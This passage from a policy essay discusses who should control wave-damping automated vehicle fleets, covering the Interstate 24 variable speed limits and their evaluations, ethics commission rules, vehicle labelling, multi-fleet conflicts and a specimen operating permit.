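Manufacturers know the most about the cars. Nissan, Toyota and General Motors all coordinated with the Nashville researchers, according to INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research. But manufacturers have little reason to delay their customers for the benefit of other drivers. Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles (CAV)* (2023), a research plan from California's road authority, notes that coordinating several vehicles is not a top priority for the industry.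 If customers complained about other drivers cutting in, a carmaker could shorten the gaps its cars leave in its next software update, and nobody outside the company would know why traffic had become less smooth.

The person at the wheel should always be able to switch smoothing off, because that only returns the car to ordinary driving. Letting them increase its effect on other drivers is harder to justify, since they can't see the traffic wave ahead or the queue on the ramp.

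A road authority can see both if it has enough sensors, so it is the best choice to set target speeds on a particular road. A legislature should decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, because a road authority deciding alone may care more about total traffic flow than about the few people who lose time. The legislature can ban a move such as braking to push someone out of a lane. Standards bodies are most useful for defining terms such as "near-crash", so that operators can't each choose a definition that makes their own record look better.

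The operator can run its own planner within those limits. Dividing responsibility this way is slower than leaving everything to the operator, but it keeps the operator from deciding how much its vehicles may delay other people.

### Speed limits that everyone can see

Road authorities can already slow traffic openly before it reaches a jam, using variable speed limit signs that show a lower limit when sensors detect slow traffic ahead. Tennessee installed 67 sets of these overhead signs, about half a mile apart, along 17 miles of Interstate 24, including the stretch where the Nashville fleet had driven. The signs went live in June 2023, seven months after the fleet test.

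Since March 2024, software trained by reinforcement learning has chosen the limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, describe how it works. Every 30 seconds, the software starts with the sign farthest down the road and works backward, choosing 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each. Several rules restrict its choice:

- A limit may be at most 10 mph higher than the one on the next sign ahead, so drivers never face a sudden large drop. This rule comes from the national manual on road signs.
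- The limit must stay close to the actual speed of traffic.
- It may not exceed the permanent maximum for that stretch.
- A single high limit may not appear between two lower ones.

The state's own traffic-management software then checks the limits before the signs display them.

Zhang and colleagues explain that keeping limits close to actual speeds makes them easy to explain to drivers, even though it rules out "more exotic wave dissipation designs." The Nashville planner's speeds did not have to be explained to drivers. The rules override the software more often when traffic is heavy. On westbound signs with a 70 mph maximum, they left the software's choice unchanged 98% of the time overall but 93% of the time in rush hour. On the eastbound side, the rush-hour figure was 86.5%.

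The evidence on safety is encouraging but weaker than the 26% lower crash rate in the summary by Zhang and colleagues. In their detailed results, crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, at times and places where the signs were showing a reduced limit or would have shown one. Elsewhere they rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. The 26% appears to be the sum of those two percentages. The signs may well have prevented some crashes, but the monthly total went from 42.0 to 42.3 while traffic grew by 6.6%.

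Two later evaluations of the Interstate 24 project also disagree. Tennessee's transportation department carried out one, which the U.S. Department of Transportation summarizes in *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026). Gu and Han carried out the other at the University of Tennessee, with funding from the same state department, and reported it in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2025).

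| | State transportation department | University of Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one | −50% | −13.8% |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $4.98 | $1.13 |
| Travel time | Negligible change | Rush-hour trip toward Nashville rose from 29.7 to 31.4 minutes |

The state's calculation covers 15 years and discounts future benefits by 3.1% a year, while the university's covers 10 years at 7%. If annual benefits were constant and all costs came at the start, these differences alone would make the state's figure about 1.7 times as high as the university's. It is actually 4.4 times as high, so most of the difference comes from what each team counted. Daniel Work, who helped design the software, also co-wrote the state's evaluation. His involvement doesn't make its figure wrong, but an approver who had seen only that evaluation would have had a much more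 favorable estimate.

Traffic toward Nashville grew by about 10%, so the longer trips are not clear evidence against the signs either. But Gu and Han also found that rush-hour congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They attribute this to the system's cautious settings, which suggests that a public authority, too, can impose delay.

Virginia's results on Interstate 95 are more persuasive in one respect, because they include a comparison with similar sections of the highway. In the first year of variable limits, crashes fell by 2% and fatal and injury crashes by 14%, according to the Commonwealth Transportation Board's *I-95 VSL Fredericksburg CTB IT Subcommittee Update*. On the comparison sections, crashes rose by 20% and fatal and injury crashes by 41%. The board acknowledges that one year is a short time.

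### Getting drivers to follow the signs

Being open about a speed limit doesn't make people obey it. A state official says in NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor indicating speed limit changes* that drivers who ignore the Interstate 24 signs can get a ticket. Yet researchers have seen traffic there going up to 30 mph over the posted limit.

Gu and Han compared the speed limits on the signs with speeds measured by radar from September 2023 to April 2024. Compliance was nearly perfect in the slowest lane, where ramps may hold speeds down, and lowest in the fast lane. Drivers complied less on the morning trip into Nashville than on the afternoon trip home, perhaps because they were late for work. These comparisons between lanes and trips are more reliable than the compliance percentages, because the written definition of compliance doesn't make clear how the researchers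 treated traffic slightly above the limit. Gu and Han recommend targeted or automated enforcement, warning that commuters may otherwise get used to ignoring the signs.

Automated cars offer another way to raise compliance. A few cars that follow the signs are meant to hold back drivers who ignore them, because those drivers cannot easily get around the automated cars. In *SAILing CAVs*, Nice, Bunting and colleagues (2023) connected an ordinary SUV's cruise control to the signs, using less than $500 of extra hardware. In morning traffic, the SUV's speed varied up to 25% less than that of a human-driven car ahead. The test involved one controlled car and did not measure the traffic behind it.

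A fleet like this would restrict the drivers behind it as much as the Nashville cars did. But it would hold them to a speed they can read and already have a legal duty to respect, which is much easier to justify than holding them to a private target. Vanderbilt University notes that signs can influence traffic only at fixed places, whereas a controlled car moves with the traffic. Cars that follow the signs partly overcome this limitation.

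The difficulty comes when almost everyone else is speeding. A car that drops to 30 mph in 60 mph traffic obeys the law and endangers the people behind it. Nice, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment*, tested a compromise:

target speed = the higher of (posted limit) and (speed of faster traffic nearby − margin), up to a fixed maximum

The driver chooses the margin, which is how far below the speed of surrounding traffic the car will drive to get closer to the posted limit. With a posted limit of 30 mph, traffic at 60 and a margin of 10, the first controlled car does 50. If the next one detects only traffic doing 50, it does 40, and the one after that does 30. The researchers argue that, with enough such cars, traffic would slow to the posted limit. On the road, their two cars followed the posted limit 16.6% of the time, exceeded it because of faster traffic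 24% of the time, and followed a slower car ahead the remaining 59.4%.

This is a sensible answer to a real danger, but it means designing a car to break the speed limit. A road authority should approve it only with a plan to bring the surrounding traffic closer to the limit, because otherwise the software becomes another reason to treat the limit as optional.

### What official ethics bodies have said

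*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of a commission appointed by Germany's transport minister, contains 20 rules for automated driving, several of which bear on who should control a speed planner. Rule 3 makes the public sector responsible for licensing and monitoring automated systems. Under Rule 12, the public is entitled to information about these systems, and an independent body should review the principles behind their programming.

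Under Rule 13, connecting and centrally controlling all vehicles is ethically questionable unless the system can safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of vehicle control. A planner for 100 cars is far from central control of all vehicles, but the Nashville cars reported their speeds to it every second. The SUV that followed the Interstate 24 signs had a less intrusive design. It downloaded the limits for every sign, about 15 kilobytes of data, and used its own GPS to find the right one, so the server did not need to know where the SUV was.

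The commission also warns against a state that tries to "nip deviant behaviour in the bud by means of social engineering." In its view, people may sometimes make unreasonable choices, such as driving more aggressively, and democratic decisions must weigh safety against freedom. This view supports visible speed limits over hidden attempts to influence drivers. But the commission also requires respect for other people's freedom and safety, so its view doesn't support a right to speed through a jam.

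*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by an independent expert group that the European Commission set up, is stricter about trade-offs. It says that less congestion cannot compensate for more physical harm. No category of road user, such as cyclists or motorcyclists, should face more risk than with conventional driving. This applies separately to each new model and software update, so an operator could not use a good earlier safety record to offset a dangerous update.

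The European group also asks for measures to protect "uninformed road users" during tests on open roads. It accepts that a car may have to break a traffic rule for safety, but never for comfort or efficiency. By that standard, a car may exceed the speed limit to avoid being hit from behind, but not to save its passengers time or reduce the fleet's fuel use.

Both documents carry weight because people from many fields wrote them, though the German commission also included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Both are less helpful on delay because the German commission concentrated on highly automated cars and the European group's safety recommendations concern physical harm. Newer official texts, such as Britain's 2026 draft principles, also leave delay mostly to traffic law.

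Research on fairness in traffic control fills some of that gap. In *Engineering social justice into traffic control for self-driving vehicles?* (2016), which the German commission lists in its bibliography, Milos Mladenovic and Tristram McPherson propose giving travelers credits that they can't buy. Travelers could spend these on priority for the trips that matter most, so someone could get to a hospital faster without the rich being able to buy their way past everyone else.

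The proposal is hard to apply to wave damping because a controlled car can't speed up for one person in the line behind it, and people in older cars would have no way to spend credits. A fleet could spread the burden more simply by using different lanes and starting points each week, so that the same commuters at the same ramp would not lose time every morning.

### Whether automated cars should carry a label

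Germany's rule 16 requires a clear distinction between a driverless system and one in which a driver remains accountable. The rule concerns responsibility and doesn't require that people outside the car be able to see the difference.

Members of the public tend to want self-driving vehicles to carry a visible sign. Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technology, reported in 2022 on a survey of about 4,800 people in the United Kingdom, in which 87% agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself and 4% disagreed. Among a smaller group of experts, only 44% agreed and 28% disagreed.

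The main objection is that people will take advantage of a car they expect to give way. Volvo planned to leave its test cars in London unmarked for this reason, after one of its engineers predicted in 2016 that drivers would challenge marked cars by braking in front of them.

Experimental evidence for that fear is mixed. In *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (2020), Fuest and colleagues put 40 people in a driving simulator with automated cars, some marked and some not, at roadworks, in a jam and during a lane change. Marking the cars made no difference to how people rated them, when people changed lanes or how closely they followed. The researchers suggest that people may have recognized even the unmarked cars by their unusual driving, and that people might adapt after repeated encounters. In the field experiment in Chung and colleagues' review, however,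 recognition did matter.

For wave damping, the objection is weaker than it looks, because drivers can see a large gap whether or not the car has a label. A label might calm the driver directly behind, who would otherwise see no reason for the gap. But it would probably also help impatient drivers spot these cars sooner, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

An operator could test whether marked cars attract more cut-ins by marking a random half of its fleet. If unmarked cars had 400 cut-ins and marked cars had 480 over the same distance, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Until such a trial takes place, an approver could reasonably require a visible marking on driverless cars and roadside notice for wave-damping cars with a driver. Anyone with a complaint would need only the license plate, place and time, which the road authority could check against a list of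 the fleet's cars.

### When two fleets share a road

The discussion so far assumes one fleet with one aim. But even the Nashville planner had two aims, saving fuel in moving waves and getting more vehicles through bottlenecks. If several companies ran fleets on the same road, such aims could conflict.

Suppose one company's cars open gaps to smooth traffic, and another's choose whichever lane is fastest for their passengers. The second company's cars would fill the gaps, and that company would have no reason to stop them. The first company could respond by closing its gaps, and drivers would then lose the benefit of smoother traffic.

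Two fleets with the same aim can also slow traffic more than either company wants. If each sets its target 5% below the speed it measures, and each measures traffic that the other has already slowed, their targets keep falling. Starting from 40 mph, five such adjustments bring traffic to 31 mph. The formula that Nice and colleagues tested in 2024 avoids this because the target can never fall below the posted limit, though the car still slows down if the traffic ahead does.

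Cars from different fleets could also end up side by side at the same low speed and block the highway, and each company could truthfully say that it had blocked only one lane.

The simplest remedy is for the road authority to publish one target speed for each stretch of road and require every fleet to use it. The authority should also apply its limit on controlled cars to all fleets combined, and test the fleets together before allowing a second fleet. A single target gives one body more power, which is what worried the German commission. Making the target public and not collecting each car's location would reduce that risk.

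### A specimen permit

Caltrans' plan shows that technical work can advance well before rules are in place. It names Interstate 210 and several highways in the San Francisco Bay Area as possible test sites, and reports that, in simulation, controlling 5% of cars could cut energy use by 10%. It calls for controllers that behave in a "socially acceptable manner," but includes no steps for permits, public notice or consent.

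The example below is for a wave-damping fleet with a person at the wheel of every car. Where a figure has a source, that source used it for another purpose and did not propose it as a legal limit.

| Term | Specimen limit | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted aims | Weakening stop-and-go waves and preventing crashes; holding traffic back before a bottleneck needs separate approval | Illustrative |
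| Share of traffic | At most 5% of vehicles in any lane, counting all fleets | Calculated from the distance at which waves returned in the test by Hayat and colleagues |
| Largest gap | 80 meters for three months, then up to 120 if cut-ins have not risen | 120 meters from the simulation by Alanqary and colleagues; the rest illustrative |
| Largest speed reduction | 10 mph below the traffic directly ahead | Borrowed from the sign rule in Zhang and colleagues; the Nashville fleet allowed 15 mph below the car's own recent average |
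| Largest delay | An average of 5 seconds per trip for any group, including drivers on ramps | Illustrative |
| Banned moves | Braking or blocking to move a driver, forcing a merge, testing a driver's attention, false signals, deliberate unpredictability, and driving side by side to hold up traffic | Follows from the ethical tests above |
| Public notice | 30 days ahead in local news and online, then signs along the route | Illustrative |
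| Logs | Target speeds and software versions for one year; full records for 30 seconds before and after any near-crash close to the car | Illustrative |
| Independent measurement | Controller on for 64 randomly chosen mornings and off for 64 | Calculated earlier for a 5% fuel saving, with an assumed variation between mornings |
| Suspension | 130 near-crashes over a distance in which ordinary cars have 100 | Calculated as the point where chance becomes unlikely |
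| Software updates | One month of testing on live traffic data before the update controls any car | Practice for the Interstate 24 signs, from Zhang and colleagues |
| Complaints | A reply from the road authority within 15 working days | Illustrative |
| End date | 12 months, renewable once after a public review | Illustrative |

The limits on gap and speed affect each other. In the earlier example, the leader slowed from 20 m/s to 5 m/s for eight seconds, and the controlled car began with a gap of 30 meters. Under the 10 mph limit and the later 120-meter cap, the controlled car could absorb the whole slowdown while holding about 15.5 m/s. Under the 80-meter cap, it would not have enough room and would have to slow to about 11 m/s. The stricter cap therefore allows less smoothing in order to discourage cut-ins. A cap much below 80 meters would make little sense, because the cars that Nice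 and colleagues tested in 2024 had a target gap of at least 55 meters at 20 m/s for safety alone.

The road authority can enforce the speed limit in advance. Tennessee's software checks every variable limit before a sign shows it, and a permit could require the operator's target speeds to pass a similar check before they reach the cars. The authority can check gaps and banned moves afterward by comparing the operator's logs with roadside cameras. If the logs are missing or don't match, the authority should suspend the permit without having to prove that anyone was harmed, because otherwise an operator could gain by losing its records.

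The evaluator needs direct access to the data. Gu and Han found that outside consultants and contractors managed much of the operating data for Interstate 24, which made independent assessment harder. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploy system-wide data integration and conduct a data quality assessment* (2026) lists a central data-sharing system among the lessons of that project. The permit should also bar the operator from announcing benefits before the evaluator confirms them. Vanderbilt University's *Real-world research reducing human-caused traffic jams* (2023) published the claim about one car influencing up to 20 others while the Nashville team still had months of analysis ahead.

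Twelve months may be too short to judge a system fairly, so the permit should be renewable once. On Interstate 24, the average rush-hour trip toward Nashville grew longer in the first full year of the signs and then became about a minute shorter in the second, which Gu and Han think may reflect drivers getting used to them. After one renewal, the permit should lapse unless the operator applies again, so that the company, rather than the drivers behind its cars, has the burden of showing a benefit.
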